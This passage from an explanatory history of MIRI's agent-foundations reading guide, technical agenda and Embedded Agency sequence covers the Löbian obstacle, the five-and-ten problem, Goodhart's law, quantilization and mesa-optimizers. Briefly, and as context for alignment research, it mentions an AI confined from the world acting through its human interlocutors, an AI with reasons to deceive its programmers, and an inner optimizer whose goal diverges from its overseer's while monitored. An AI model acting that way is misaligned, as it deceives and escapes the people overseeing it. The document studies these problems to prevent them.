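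The home programmer and Soares also disagreed about how soon dangerous AI might arrive. The programmer thought it could be 5 to 20 years away and wanted MIRI to work on quicker measures, such as confining an AI so that it couldn't affect the outside world. Soares's 95 per cent range was 5 to 150 years, with an average of around 50. He replied that even a confined AI affects the world through the people who talk to it. Ten years later, MIRI's leaders gave up on agent foundations largely because they no longer expected it to produce results in time.

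The textbook was soon back on MIRI's page. Soares had said he might add it to the optional tools, and a commenter noticed it near the bottom. The basics now include a section on AI, alongside statistics and machine learning, and Soares says that knowing the modern field is important for putting MIRI's work in context.

### What readers did with it

One commenter on the LessWrong post wrote that having a sensible map was a real motivation to study, and reported being a quarter of the way through the discrete mathematics textbook. A newcomer to the site was equally far through a discrete mathematics book. Both had started with a subject that Soares considered optional. They agreed to arrange a joint study schedule by private message and invited others to join. The newcomer also suggested a shared place to record progress, so that MIRI could see how many people were studying and where they got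 stuck.

In *Book Review*, a software developer named David describes starting with set theory. He had studied about two months of university mathematics. Paul Halmos's *Naive Set Theory* was too terse for him, and he spent at least as much time on other sources as on the book. He put it down twice to finish other books, and postponed the exercises until he had learned how to write proofs. He thought the guide was excellent but should probably recommend a different introduction to set theory.

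Alex Turner is the guide's best-documented reader. In early 2018 he was a second-year doctoral student researching molecules. He had become alarmed about AI and remembered little formal mathematics. At first he read about a textbook a month, and he reviewed them on LessWrong under the name TurnTrout. His series *Becoming Stronger*, which he described as his journey through the guide, eventually covered fifteen books. Several were on subjects outside the guide, including two volumes of real analysis and one book on economics.

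Turner finished Halmos in just over a week while taking a heavy load of courses. According to his review, *Set Up for Success*, he spent three hours staring at the proof of Zorn's lemma, a standard tool for showing that something exists without constructing it. He understood the proof on the bus home and wrote his own version. He also wasted an hour trying to see how set theory "builds" a function. In set theory, a function is a fixed collection of pairs of inputs and outputs, whereas a programmer naturally thinks of it as a procedure.

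He worried that without teachers he might believe he had learned the material properly, then go to a MIRIx workshop and find that his standards had been too low. Commenters on his published review told him that exercises give instant feedback and that he would get used to the right level of rigour by reading more. One offered to ask a friend to check his proofs. A mathematician spotted a mistake in his definition of a family, which picks one object from each of several sets, and he rewrote the definition.

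Turner's career changed quickly, though the textbooks had little to do with it. *Swimming Upstream* describes how he applied for a summer internship at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. Applicants needed a strong mathematical background and a research proposal, and he had not yet read any results in AI safety. He opened a 29-page paper on open problems, chose the most interesting one, and had an idea after about twenty minutes. He tried hard to disprove it and ran experiments, which supported it. The center accepted him, and he found a new adviser and moved his doctorate to AI safety, at the risk of losing his funding.

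Until then he had believed he had to study for years before he was worthy of doing research. If he had waited to finish the guide, he would have missed the internship.

Turner later concluded that he had learned to read mathematics and write proofs, but had not retained about 95 per cent of the books' contents. In early 2020 he failed an interview because he couldn't do an integral from high school calculus, and then went back to studying algebraic topology. He remembered real analysis because he used it in his research. He began making flashcards and reviewing them every day, read several subjects at once, and no longer finished every book. His experience supports Altair's rule of learning a branch of mathematics only after running into a few problems it would have helped with.

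Other readers used the guide more casually. In *A Few Thoughts on My Self-Study for Alignment Research*, one reader describes picking whatever sounded interesting from MIRI's guide and a later study guide by John Wentworth.

### A researcher who hadn't read the books

Some years later, a LessWrong reader pointed out that the reading list had hardly changed while MIRI's researchers had started several new lines of work, and asked whether it was still enough to prepare someone to contribute. Scott Garrabrant, who joined MIRI in 2015, answered that nobody had really updated the list since before he arrived. He had read almost none of the books, but he believed Soares had learned a lot of mathematics from many of them.

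Garrabrant tried to reconstruct the reasoning behind the list. In his account, anyone who wants a philosophically solid understanding of something should probably start with mathematics, and in a preparadigmatic field they should aim for breadth and foundations. If they want to understand minds, they might pay a little more attention to logic, probability, optimisation and algorithms. He endorsed all of this reasoning but had little to say about the choice of textbooks.

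This is closer to Helm's principle than to the one Soares gave in 2014. Soares had cut the list down to what research required at the time, but the research had since moved on. The list still offered a decent general education in mathematics for people interested in minds.

Garrabrant advised anyone planning to spend two years learning all the mathematics before asking MIRI for a job to discuss the plan with someone there first. He encouraged people to learn some mathematics if they would still want to understand minds even if MIRI switched to global poverty, but he had no better advice than the list on which mathematics to learn. Vanessa Kosoy, who runs a separate research programme, answered the same question with different reading and named functional analysis and Markov decision processes among the important subjects, so a newcomer would have had to choose a researcher to follow before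 choosing the books.

Garrabrant became one of MIRI's leading researchers without the books on the list, so finishing it was not a requirement. The books may still have been useful, since he could have learned the same mathematics elsewhere.

### The notes at the top of the page

MIRI added three notes to the guide over the years. The September 2016 note says that the guide covers only the agent foundations agenda and refers readers to a separate document for MIRI's new machine learning agenda.

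By March 2019 MIRI acknowledged that it had only lightly updated the guide since 2015. It now advised people with a background in computer science or software engineering to apply for its AI risk workshops and for engineering jobs, which required no prior familiarity with its research. This followed a change of strategy. *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* (Nate Soares, 2018) gave the background to a research programme that MIRI had begun in 2017, and explained why MIRI would share less of its research by default, which meant that a public reading list could not prepare newcomers for all of it.

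For people who still wanted to learn about agent foundations, the 2019 note recommended *Embedded Agency*, a general field guide to alignment research, and a set of exercises by Garrabrant. Readers were now meant to consult the old textbooks and papers afterwards, for topics they wanted to pursue.

In June 2022 MIRI added that it was hiring less and had stopped running the workshops, at least for the time being. It again recommended the field guide, along with an independent researcher's advice on getting started and a collection of conversations from late 2021. It directed further questions to LessWrong or to Buck Shlegeris, who worked at a different organisation, Redwood Research. Around the guide's later years, a reader who found that reading list out of date posted a *Question* about MIRI's corrigibility agenda and asked whether MIRI had stopped updating the list.

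In July 2026 all three notes were still there, with the one from 2022 at the top. None mentioned that the Agent Foundations team had left MIRI in 2024, and the guide below them still explained how researchers generally join the team.

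## The technical agenda papers as a way in

Soares suggested that experienced mathematicians and AI researchers start with MIRI's technical agenda, a set of eight documents from late 2014 and early 2015. The set includes an overview, six supporting papers on corrigibility, decision theory, logical uncertainty, Vingean reflection, realistic world-models and value learning, and an annotated bibliography. MIRI announced the overview in *Our new technical research agenda overview* (December 2014). Soares, who had finished his eighteen weeks of textbooks about a year earlier, was an author of all eight documents. Benja Fallenstein co-wrote the overview and four of the supporting papers.

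### What each document was for

The overview, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), explains in about a dozen pages why anyone should work on these problems. It is written for technically trained readers and assumes some computer science and logic. It explains corrigibility and logical uncertainty, but uses Turing machines, utility functions and Peano Arithmetic (the standard axioms for whole numbers) without defining them.

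The supporting papers give the motivation for each topic and discuss its open problems at more length. On its page for the whole set, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, MIRI wrote that it hoped these problems would guide researchers who wanted to do early work on alignment. The papers are not all easy introductions, and Soares suggests a series of blog posts for anyone who finds the decision theory paper moves too quickly.

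The bibliography summarises recent research in each area as of January 2015. It was useful to readers who had already chosen a topic and wanted to know what others had tried. The research guide was for people at an earlier stage, who needed to know which textbook to read first and which paper to read next.

The overview contains fourteen short, named "technical problems" and one "philosophical problem", each with a reference to a fuller discussion. One of them, on logical counterfactuals, comes from the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two players each get 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Whatever the other player does, defecting earns one more point than cooperating, so standard causal reasoning recommends it.

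If both players are copies of the same deterministic program, they always make the same choice, so the only possible results are 2 points each or 1 point each, and cooperating is better. To explain why, a theory has to describe what the other copy would do if this one chose differently, even though neither can physically affect the other. Soares and Fallenstein then ask what counts as a copy. The other player might run the same algorithm in a different programming language, or make the same choice only 98 per cent of the time.

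This introduces the problem well, because readers can see what is wrong before learning any formalism. Elsewhere the overview is much harder. In the part on logical uncertainty, Soares and Fallenstein ask, "What prior distribution places nonzero probability on the set of complete extensions of PA?" PA is Peano Arithmetic, and a complete extension adds enough axioms to settle every arithmetical statement. A reader who hasn't taken a logic course would probably have to stop there.

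### The argument for choosing these problems

Soares and Fallenstein begin with three challenges: how to build an AI system that reliably pursues the goals it is given, how to specify good goals, and how to make the system cooperate when people correct their own mistakes. Most of the problems researchers could already work on concerned reliability.

Soares and Fallenstein doubt that testing alone can establish that a system will behave well. They cite an experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell set out to make an oscillator using a genetic algorithm, a program that improves designs through variation and selection. The algorithm turned the tracks on a circuit board into a makeshift radio, which picked up oscillating signals from nearby computers. A simulation containing only the features that seemed relevant would never have produced this design. A far more intelligent system could find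 stranger solutions, so Soares and Fallenstein want a theory of why a system should behave well outside its tests.

Such a theory has to specify the problem that the system is meant to solve and explain why the system solves it. The explanation has to wait for a practical design, but people can work on the specification now. Soares and Fallenstein compare the specification to Shannon's account of perfect chess, and use an essay by Edgar Allan Poe to show that Shannon's idea was not obvious. In 1836 Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the one before, while no chess move follows necessarily from the position. Shannon's tree of possible moves removes this difficulty, since a machine can consider all the replies without knowing which one the opponent will choose.

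They then chose topics by four criteria. A topic had to be tractable, with concrete questions people could start on immediately. It had to be uncrowded, which ruled out program verification because that subject, though essential, already had an active research community. It also had to focus on making AI safe, and to be something people couldn't safely leave to an AI system. An AI system that was good at engineering could improve computer vision even if its own vision was poor, but programmers shouldn't ask a system that has reasons to deceive them to work out how to remove those reasons.

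The focus criterion is the hardest to defend. Soares and Fallenstein admit that better theories of decision-making and logical uncertainty could help build intelligent systems of any kind. They reply that developers could probably create superintelligence using poorly understood methods, but could not make it safe that way. If trial and error can produce safety as well as capability, much of the case for doing the theory first disappears.

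After reading the overview carefully, a commenter on the LessWrong post *MIRI's technical research agenda* objected that they expected safety and capability to develop together. The commenter had found even a primitive prototype immensely valuable for thinking about safety.

The original overview gives most of these reasons at the end. A revised version, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), moves the criteria to the introduction. This is better for newcomers, who otherwise have to read about ten pages of open problems before finding out why the authors picked them.

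### Could unlimited computing power solve it?

The chess comparison applies a test that Soares stated more directly in his 2015 essay *MIRI's Approach*. The test is to ask what researchers still couldn't solve if the challenge were far simpler, for example if they had lots of computing power and very simple goals.

Chess, by contrast, has what the reference page *unbounded analysis* calls an "unbounded solution", a method that works but needs an impossibly large computer. Shannon's method is one because the tree of possible games is finite, since the rules make a game a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. Chess programmers only had to find an approximation that needed less computation. But a faster computer would not have helped anyone find the diamonds in an arbitrary model of the world, or identify the best action for an embedded agent.

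Logical uncertainty fits the test less neatly. A reasoner with unlimited computing power could simulate the Rube Goldberg machine and would have nothing to be uncertain about. Researchers lacked a definition of good reasoning for a reasoner that can't run the simulation. They could assume unlimited computing power while looking for that definition, but the reasoner they were describing had to have limits.

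Outside experts noticed this tension in 2016, when Open Philanthropy, a large funder, commissioned reviews of MIRI's work while considering a grant to it. In *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), one reviewer called it "intriguing if not self-defeating" to assume unbounded computing power when the question arises from a shortage of it. Another pointed out that one of MIRI's algorithms takes doubly exponential time, roughly 2^(2^n) steps, which is a 309-digit number when n = 10.

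Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, replied that no computer could run the existing ideal theories at all, so "doubly exponential" mainly meant "computable", which he counted as progress. That is reasonable for the first step of a theory, but going from uncomputable to extremely slow doesn't show that the theory will ever help with a practical system.

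### The Löbian obstacle, step by step

The Löbian obstacle is the clearest example of a problem that a newcomer could meet in the overview and then study in depth. It arises because an AI system may design its own successor. The system can't check everything a more intelligent successor would do, because if it could, the successor wouldn't be more intelligent. It therefore needs a general reason to trust the successor. People often use formal proofs when they want very high reliability, as in autopilot software, so Soares and Fallenstein begin with agents that rely on proofs.

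Let T be a formal system such as Peano Arithmetic. Logicians can encode proofs as numbers, so T can express statements about what T itself proves. Löb's theorem is:

If T proves "if T proves P, then P", then T proves P.

According to the theorem, T can prove the statement in quotation marks only when it already proves P. The statement sounds harmless, since it means only that P is true if T proves it. Because T never proves anything false, one might expect T to prove the statement for every P, including false ones.

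A short proof uses Gödel's result that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves "if T proves P, then P". Adding the axiom "P is false" to T gives a new system, T*, which proves that T does not prove P.

But if T does not prove P, then adding "P is false" to T cannot cause a contradiction. This reasoning also works inside T*, so T* proves its own consistency. By Gödel's result, T* is inconsistent. So T together with "P is false" leads to a contradiction, and therefore T proves P.

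One of Open Philanthropy's advisers described a model problem that shows why this matters. An operating system can rewrite its own code but must never overwrite a certain file. The current version, Old, executes a command only if it has found a proof in T that the command preserves the file. Its proposed replacement, New, follows the same rule but finds proofs faster and considers commands that Old has never examined. Installing New is also a command, so Old needs a proof in T that New will preserve the file.

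Old can read New's code, and T proves the following about any command c:

If New executes c, then T proves that c preserves the file.

Old needs something slightly different:

If New executes c, then c preserves the file.

The obvious way to get from "T proves that c preserves the file" to "c preserves the file" is to prove in T that the first implies the second, for every command c that New might consider. By Löb's theorem, T can prove this implication only for commands that it already proves safe. To prove it for all commands, T would have to prove that every command preserves the file, including the command to delete it.

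The delete command also shows why another route doesn't help. Suppose New searches all the proofs in T and would delete the file if it found a proof that deletion preserves it. Old has to prove that New will never find one. T already proves that deletion destroys the file, so a proof of the opposite would make T inconsistent. Old would therefore need a proof in T that T is consistent, and Gödel showed that a consistent T has no such proof. Old has to reject New, although both versions follow the same rule and New would never delete the file.

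Old can still accept some successors. It could approve a version that only executes commands from a list it has already proved safe, or it could check every proof up to some length that New might find. Either way, Old does the successor's thinking in advance, so there is little point in having a more intelligent successor.

A careful reader can follow this argument in an afternoon, but checking it requires a course in first-order logic that covers the incompleteness theorems. Soares then recommends four papers, and another on recursive ordinals (a way of counting past infinity) for understanding the partial solutions. At the pace he kept in 2013, someone starting without any logic would need months of evening study.

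The overview explains the obstacle through Gödel's result and never states Löb's theorem, so a newcomer who stopped there would learn the problem's name but not why it has that name.

### Ways around the obstacle

Another of Open Philanthropy's advisers thought there were easier solutions. One was to give Old a stronger system than New by adding to T the axiom that whatever T proves is true. Old could then approve a successor that used plain T. By adding more axioms of this kind, the designers could allow for ten generations, or a million. Each generation would have a weaker system than the one before, and the last could not approve a successor like itself.

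Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar had implemented something similar in HOL, a system for computer-checked proofs. They assumed that a series of enormous infinite sets exists, and each additional set gave the system another level of trust. An outside reviewer believed they were the first to demonstrate any chosen number of levels in a general-purpose system of that kind, but pointed out that nobody had yet used the implementation to verify a program that updates itself.

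Soares replied that MIRI wasn't planning to run agents that reason in arithmetic, and wasn't just refusing to choose a big number. He said it was interested in the obstacle because the best available models of abstract reasoning couldn't handle reasoning about themselves, and it treated the trouble with successors as a symptom of this. An agent can also trust its successor too much. In the procrastination paradox, an agent has to make sure that someone eventually presses a button. It leaves the button alone because it trusts its successor to make sure of this, the successor does the same, and nobody ever presses it.

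The advisers' more serious objection was that real AI systems would not work by proving theorems. One adviser expected them to rely mostly on heuristics and use logic only when it was useful. Another thought that a system judging its own reliability from the kinds of evidence people use would probably not have the problem. Soares largely agreed with the second adviser and noted that people manage to trust themselves most of the time. But he argued that a heuristic probably won't work well if it approximates an ideal method that doesn't work.

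The advisers seem to have been right about the systems, since the leading AI models of 2026 are trained neural networks whose reliability people judge mainly by testing. The Löbian obstacle is therefore weak evidence of a danger in current AI. It is still a very good teaching problem, because a definition of trust that sounds sensible provably fails.

The same theorem can also help agents trust one another. Soares and Fallenstein's overview describes work by Mihály Bárász and colleagues on programs that play the prisoner's dilemma after reading each other's source code. If each program cooperates exactly when it finds a proof in T that the other will cooperate, both can end up cooperating, even though it might seem that each would wait forever for the other.

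Let P be the statement that both programs cooperate. If T proves P, then each program finds a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate and P is true. This reasoning can be formalized in T, so T proves "if T proves P, then P". By Löb's theorem, T proves P, and both programs cooperate. As long as T proves only true statements, neither program will cooperate with an opponent that defects. Working through both examples teaches a student much more about Löb's theorem than reading its statement would.

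### Could outsiders tell why the work mattered?

The agenda papers gave the field a shared list of named problems that people could cite. Before that, a newcomer often had to work out from a technical report why anyone had written it. Soares admits that most of the other reports on Vingean reflection "don't explain their motivations well". The supporting papers were meant to explain the motivation for each topic.

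For the 2016 reviews, Open Philanthropy recruited seven computer science professors and a graduate student, along with four of its own technical advisers, and published most of their reviews of three papers. The reviews covered research papers from 2015 and 2016, not the eight agenda documents, so they show how much difficulty remained for a reader who had finished the introductions.

The reviewers disagreed about the writing. The outside reviewer of Fallenstein and Kumar's paper found it exceptionally well written, though only for readers with a strong background in proof software. The reviewer guessed that about twenty people in the world could start such a project immediately. One adviser thought "Inductive Coherence", a paper on assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, was significantly better written than the average conference submission, but an outside reviewer wanted a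 clearer statement of its main result. One outside reviewer thought the third paper, on predicting computations whose results arrive after longer and longer delays, was pretty well written apart from its loose proofs, while another found it needlessly complicated.

Reviewers agreed more that the papers were poorly motivated. An outside reviewer of "Inductive Coherence" couldn't see why its mathematical properties were the right ones to study, and had reacted similarly to two or three other MIRI papers after a quick look. An adviser found that Fallenstein and Kumar hardly mentioned AI safety. The adviser who reviewed the paper on delays wasn't sure what obstacles MIRI saw to safe AI, and had to "speculate" about why it cared.

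Soares had expected this. Before the reviews, he gave a 60 per cent chance that outside reviewers would rate "Inductive Coherence" as "meh", and predicted that most would not quite understand what problem it was trying to solve. Afterwards he conceded that the paper lacked natural examples and that the notation in the paper on delays was more unusual than it needed to be. He wrote that neither paper was very compelling on its own. MIRI was interested in them together because simple methods for respecting logical relationships clashed with simple methods for learning statistical patterns, and someone who read only one of the papers could easily have missed this. Attempts to combine the advantages of both kinds of method led to logical induction.

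He also gave a short example that would have helped by showing why the overview's question about "complete extensions of PA" is hard. Peano Arithmetic (PA) has infinitely many axioms. Suppose a reasoner treats them as independent and gives each a probability of 0.9. The probability that the first hundred are all true is then about 0.00003, and the probability that all of them are true is zero. The reasoner can't calculate what would follow if the axioms were true, because that means dividing by zero.

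Soares thought the deeper difficulty was that choosing which problems to pursue depends on mathematical intuition, and that the reasoning behind a half-formed intuition is very hard to explain. He may be right, but an example or a better introduction would have resolved several of the reviewers' complaints.

Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made relatively limited progress and, tentatively, that the agenda had little potential to reduce risk compared with other research it might fund. It gave MIRI $500,000 instead of the $1.5 million a year for two years that it had considered. One of its programme officers, Daniel Dewey, had spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda and had talked with MIRI's staff many times, but Open Philanthropy was still not confident that it fully understood the research. Most newcomers had only the papers until 2018, when MIRI's researchers used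 drawings to explain much the same problems again.

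## The illustrated Embedded Agency sequence

On 29 October 2018 Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, both MIRI researchers, published the first of a series of posts that look like pages from a comic, with handwritten, colour-coded text and robots drawn by Demski. Four more posts followed, one for each group of open problems, and then an afterword. On 15 November they posted a longer version in ordinary type, which GreaterWrong (2018), an alternative site for reading LessWrong, lists as a 54-minute read. A lightly rewritten version appeared on arXiv in early 2019.

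In August 2020 Demski and Garrabrant substantially revised all the versions. Most of the new material was Demski's. Bensinger and Demski reported in *Updates and additions to Embedded Agency* that Demski felt the old version often "gestured at an idea but didn't go far enough to really explain". Some topics that had taken a few sentences now had full sections, and the hardest example had a slower introduction.

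### From Alexei's world to Emmy's

Demski and Garrabrant start with Alexei, the video-game player, because people already understand agents like him. He is unsure only about which game he is playing. He can treat himself as an unchanging atom because he isn't made of the same stuff as the game. Demski and Garrabrant feel they really understand Alexei, thanks to AIXI, and they want to understand Emmy equally well.

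Unlike Alexei, Emmy is smaller than her world, is made of the same stuff as it, can change herself, and has no fixed channels for input and output. Each difference suggests a group of problems, though the groups overlap. For example, a world much larger than Emmy may contain copies of her, which makes it unclear where her outputs are. This contrast teaches much better than a list of topics, because a reader who has seen why Alexei's life is easy can guess many of Emmy's problems before reaching them.

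MIRI's earlier name for the subject was "naturalized agency". The researchers changed it because computer scientists kept asking what "naturalized" meant, and the answer was always "embedded". The new word also confused a reader who was translating the sequence into Russian, and who asked whether an agent is embedded in its world as the whole numbers are embedded in the real numbers, or as a graphics chip is embedded in a laptop. The laptop is the better comparison, and it doesn't depend on Emmy having a robot body, since an AI system without one still runs on physical hardware.

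### Four groups of problems

The sequence presents decision theory as the problem of how to choose well without a function from actions to results. In one example, a card game, Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states a probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. Bob loses the least, on average, if he is honest.

Suppose Alice draws a low card. If she shows it, Bob says 0 and she loses nothing. But if she always shows low cards, Bob will know that any hidden card is high, and she will lose a dollar each time she draws a high one, an average of 50 cents a game. If she never shows her card, Bob always says one half and she loses 25 cents a game. So before the game she would want to commit to hiding even a low card.

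Under updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai introduced in 2009, an agent should do whatever its earlier self would have committed to. This works only if the earlier self could foresee every situation, and an agent smaller than its world can't do that. Demski and Garrabrant use this failure to lead into the next topic, and make most of their transitions this way.

Embedded world-models are models that fit inside an agent much smaller than the world. Emmy's head is part of her world, so a complete model would have to include a complete model of her head. One reader objected that some fractals contain perfect miniature copies of themselves. Another replied that this requires infinite sets, while real computers have finite memory. An accurate model can also be impossible because the world reacts to it. For example, if builders will look at a map of an unfinished road and then build the road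 somewhere else, no map of its final route can be right.

Robust delegation is about how an agent can pass on its goals to a more capable successor or to its own future self. It includes the Löbian obstacle. Demski and Garrabrant also consider the problem from the successor's side, comparing it to helping a toddler who is confused about the universe and can seem to want almost anything, depending on which questions you ask.

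The other main difficulty in delegation is Goodhart's law. A measure that usually goes along with what people want tends to stop doing so once someone optimises for it. The sequence describes four ways this can happen:

- A measure is only loosely related to the goal, as height is to skill at basketball, so a team of the tallest players will disappoint anyone who expects the general trend to hold for them.
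- Strong optimisation reaches extreme cases in which the usual relationship breaks down.
- The relationship isn't causal in the right way, so carrying an umbrella won't make it rain.
- Another agent manipulates the measure on purpose.

Statistics can help when a measurement is only loosely related to the true value. Suppose players' true scores nearly always lie between −3 and 3, but a faulty test adds or subtracts exactly 10. A reading of 11 must then come from a player whose true score is 1, and a reading of −8 from one whose true score is 2, so someone who knows how the test errs can tell that the player with the lower reading is better. The first version of the sequence treated this kind of correction as a complete solution. Demski dropped that claim in 2020 because the calculation is often impractical and its accuracy depends on one's assumptions about the errors.

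For the extreme cases, Demski and Garrabrant explain Jessica Taylor's method of quantilization. It starts from a range of actions in which the measure is wrong by no more than c on average. The agent picks at random from the best fraction f of these actions, instead of taking the best one. Even if all the error is concentrated in that fraction, the agent overestimates its choice by at most c/f on average. If c is 0.02 and the agent chooses from the top 1 per cent, the limit is 2. Choosing from a smaller fraction seems to give better results but raises the limit, and somebody still has to supply the range of actions and estimate c.

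Subsystem alignment is about conflict inside an agent. An agent that builds houses may set up a part whose only goal is to build stairs. It may also create a part with its own goal by accident. For example, a program that searches through many possible solutions may settle on one that is itself searching for something. If the outer program's goal is to make pizza, the inner one's goal may be to knead dough, which is useful while the outer program is monitoring it but isn't the same goal. In the 2020 version, Demski and Garrabrant call the inner program a mesa-optimizer. Subsystem alignment was the main subject that MIRI's earlier agenda had not included.

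### The five-and-ten problem

In one example from the sequence, an agent that cares only about money can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. It should obviously take the ten, but Demski and Garrabrant describe a reasonable-looking agent that takes the five.

There are two programs, and each can refer to the other's code. The universe program, U, outputs whatever the agent chooses, 5 or 10. The agent program, A, spends a long time searching for proofs of statements of this form:

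If A outputs 5, then U outputs x, and if A outputs 10, then U outputs y.

Here x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. A outputs 5 if it finds a proof of a statement in which x is greater than y, and 10 otherwise. Taking the five would lead to 5 and taking the ten to 10, so one would expect A to find no such proof and take the ten.

Now consider the following statement, P:

If A outputs 5, then U outputs 5, and if A outputs 10, then U outputs 0.

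Suppose P is provable. Given enough time, A will find the proof. Since 5 is greater than 0, A will output 5, and so will U, which makes the first half of P true. The second half says what happens if A outputs 10. In standard logic, an "if" statement with a false condition is true whatever comes after it. Since A doesn't output 10, the second half of P is true as well.

This argument relies only on the code of the two programs, so A's proof system can carry it out. The system therefore proves "if P is provable, then P is true". By Löb's theorem, it then proves P, so A finds the proof and takes the five.

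Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. A takes the five because it has proved that the ten would bring it nothing, which is true only because A takes the five. Each step is valid and A never believes anything false, although the reasoning sounds circular. Thinking for longer doesn't help, because A needs plenty of time to find the proof.

Demski and Garrabrant admit that the example is slightly rigged, because A takes the five whenever it finds the right kind of proof and takes the ten only by default. In a fairer version, the agent would accept any proof about what both actions lead to, then take the better action. If it looked for short proofs first, it would take the ten, since the true values are very easy to prove. But if someone rewrites the universe program to do the same thing in a more complicated way, the proof of the true values gets longer while the spurious proof hardly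 does, so the agent finds the spurious proof first.

A common suggestion is that a real agent is never quite certain what it will do. Demski and Garrabrant reply that an agent that is 95 per cent sure it faces this problem can make the same mistake within the 95 per cent. Uncertainty can also lead to strange predictions. Suppose a robot always turns left and knows it would turn right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects turning right to be a disaster, because in those cases it would have gone insane. The robot's reasoning has gone wrong if this expectation is why it always turns left.

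The agent could instead try each action occasionally at random and learn from the results, as long as it can't predict when it will do so. This works better, but an action taken as a matter of policy may have different consequences from the same action taken at random. Suppose an applicant for a security guard job is interviewed by an excellent judge of character. The interviewer might not predict a single random theft, which could be lucrative, but would turn down an applicant who was the sort of person who steals.

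One reader suggested using a weaker logic, in which an "if" statement isn't automatically true when its condition is false. That would at least block the step about the moon and the cheese. The reader didn't work out whether an agent using this logic could still prove enough to make good decisions.

People don't seem to have this problem. Someone who knows they will take the ten may have absurd ideas about what taking the five would imply ("I'd have to be blind!"), but they still see that they would end up with less money. Demski and Garrabrant use the example because nobody can say exactly what people are doing right, even when everything about the world is known, not because they worry that future machines will pick up the wrong banknote.

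### The same difficulty as a program called Universe

Soares had posed much the same difficulty in the research guide, using a program called Universe. The agent in that program outputs Two, although Three would be best. It makes an ordinary mistake because its table of beliefs is wrong, and it will output Three if someone corrects the table.

Soares leaves the reader to work out the philosophical difficulty, which is that a fixed program can only output Two. Many readers will see at once that Three is best and wonder what is supposed to be hard. The five-and-ten problem is the better example for teaching, although it requires some logic, because the agent itself has to answer the question, and it chooses badly even though all its beliefs are true.

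Demski and Garrabrant also explain why Soares's puzzle looks so easy. A reader solves it by imagining a different agent in the same universe. To do this, the reader must already have divided the universe into an agent and everything else, with a hole where the agent goes, which "is most of the work". An agent inside the universe can't just look at the code and see where the hole is.

Soares introduces another topic with a puzzle about a program that has such a hole. One function in a universe program is missing, and the reader has to supply an agent to fill it. The program then runs, and the agent's score depends on how well it learns what the universe program is. Nobody knew how to do the scoring, because it is unclear what counts as learning a program that one is part of. The sequence covers this problem under embedded world-models.

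The guide covered spurious proofs only through a link to a post by Vladimir Slepnev, deep in its longest reading path. The next item was a paper on a trick known as playing chicken with the universe, in which an agent that proves it won't take some action immediately takes it. A newcomer could easily have given up before reaching either.

### One mystery instead of a list

When a reader asked what share of the alignment problem embedded agency made up, Garrabrant declined to give a figure. He called the sequence a "refactoring" of agent foundations, a programmer's term for reorganising code without changing what it does. The earlier agenda had listed things MIRI wished it understood about aligning AI, and the sequence presented mostly the same problems as parts of one central mystery.

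Garrabrant also compared agent foundations to science, and most other alignment research to engineering. In his account, other researchers make a plan for safe AI, look for what is wrong with it, and try to fix it, while he and his colleagues try to build up understanding until the problem seems easier. He illustrated this with a story told by Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher. Garrabrant had once asked Hubinger how a fixed number of very simple robots could explore any maze. Hubinger proposed solutions and looked for counterexamples, whereas Garrabrant would prove everything he could about the robots until he had proved that he had a solution. Garrabrant thought the story didn't quite capture his approach, but he couldn't think of a better one.

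He added that such work was more likely to help if a lot of time was left, because it was meant to be the start of a long journey. In *Agent foundations*, Altair is less happy with the comparison to science. Researchers in the field want to understand something in the real world, but their methods are almost entirely mathematical or philosophical, and Altair suspects this is one reason many people don't "get" it.

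The afterword, MIRI's *Embedded Curiosities*, explains why the sequence presents the problems as puzzles. When researchers justify each problem by its use in AI safety, readers tend to look for a particular accident that solving it would prevent. Demski and Garrabrant were worried that developers would build powerful systems using the wrong basic concepts, much as evolution produced human brains without understanding them. They were not imagining that a future AI system would go wrong by being "too Bayesian", or that anyone would write one in second-order logic. They also thought that curiosity makes people check their assumptions, while people in a hurry for something useful are tempted to rely on shaky ones.

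In 2013 MIRI concluded that its most novel results came from people who kept the purpose of the work in mind. The sequence mostly leaves that purpose to the afterword, which avoids a long argument at the start and suits readers who like puzzles and have no settled opinion about AI risk. But someone who reads only the main posts may learn to explain the five-and-ten problem without knowing why a safety organisation cares about it.

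### How readers received it

Readers most often praised the sequence for finally making sense of MIRI's work. One wrote that it made them feel they understood MIRI's research for the first time. Another, who had no technical training and was reading it as background for a novel, found it pretty easy to follow. A third wrote that it helped them see how the decision theory problems people had discussed on LessWrong for years were related, since they all came from agents being part of their environments.

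A LessWrong moderator added the first post to the site's curated list of recommended writing and said that it and its sequels might be their favourite posts of the past year. The moderator found it exceptionally accessible for something so technical and compared it to *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, one of the books that Soares had dropped from Helm's list. One reader complained that the page loaded much more slowly than they could read it, so the site's staff compressed the images.

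A year later, LessWrong's users voted on the best posts of 2018. One person who nominated "Embedded Agents" said they didn't know the formal work well enough to work out the intuitions behind it, so it helped that someone had written them down. Another called it the friendliest explanation of MIRI's agenda. The post came first of 75, with 209 points to the runner-up's 183, and also came first among members of the Alignment Forum. However, only 59 people voted, mostly established users of the site, so the result is better evidence of what people who already followed the subject thought of the sequence than of how well it taught beginners.

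The sequence has nevertheless become the standard introduction. LessWrong's page on embedded agency credits Demski and Garrabrant with the canonical explanation of the idea, but warns that it isn't a fully formalised research agenda. The Alignment Forum's page *Agent foundations* defines the field with a list of confusions taken mostly from the sequence. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, published an audio version of the first post for one of them.

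### Objections to the argument

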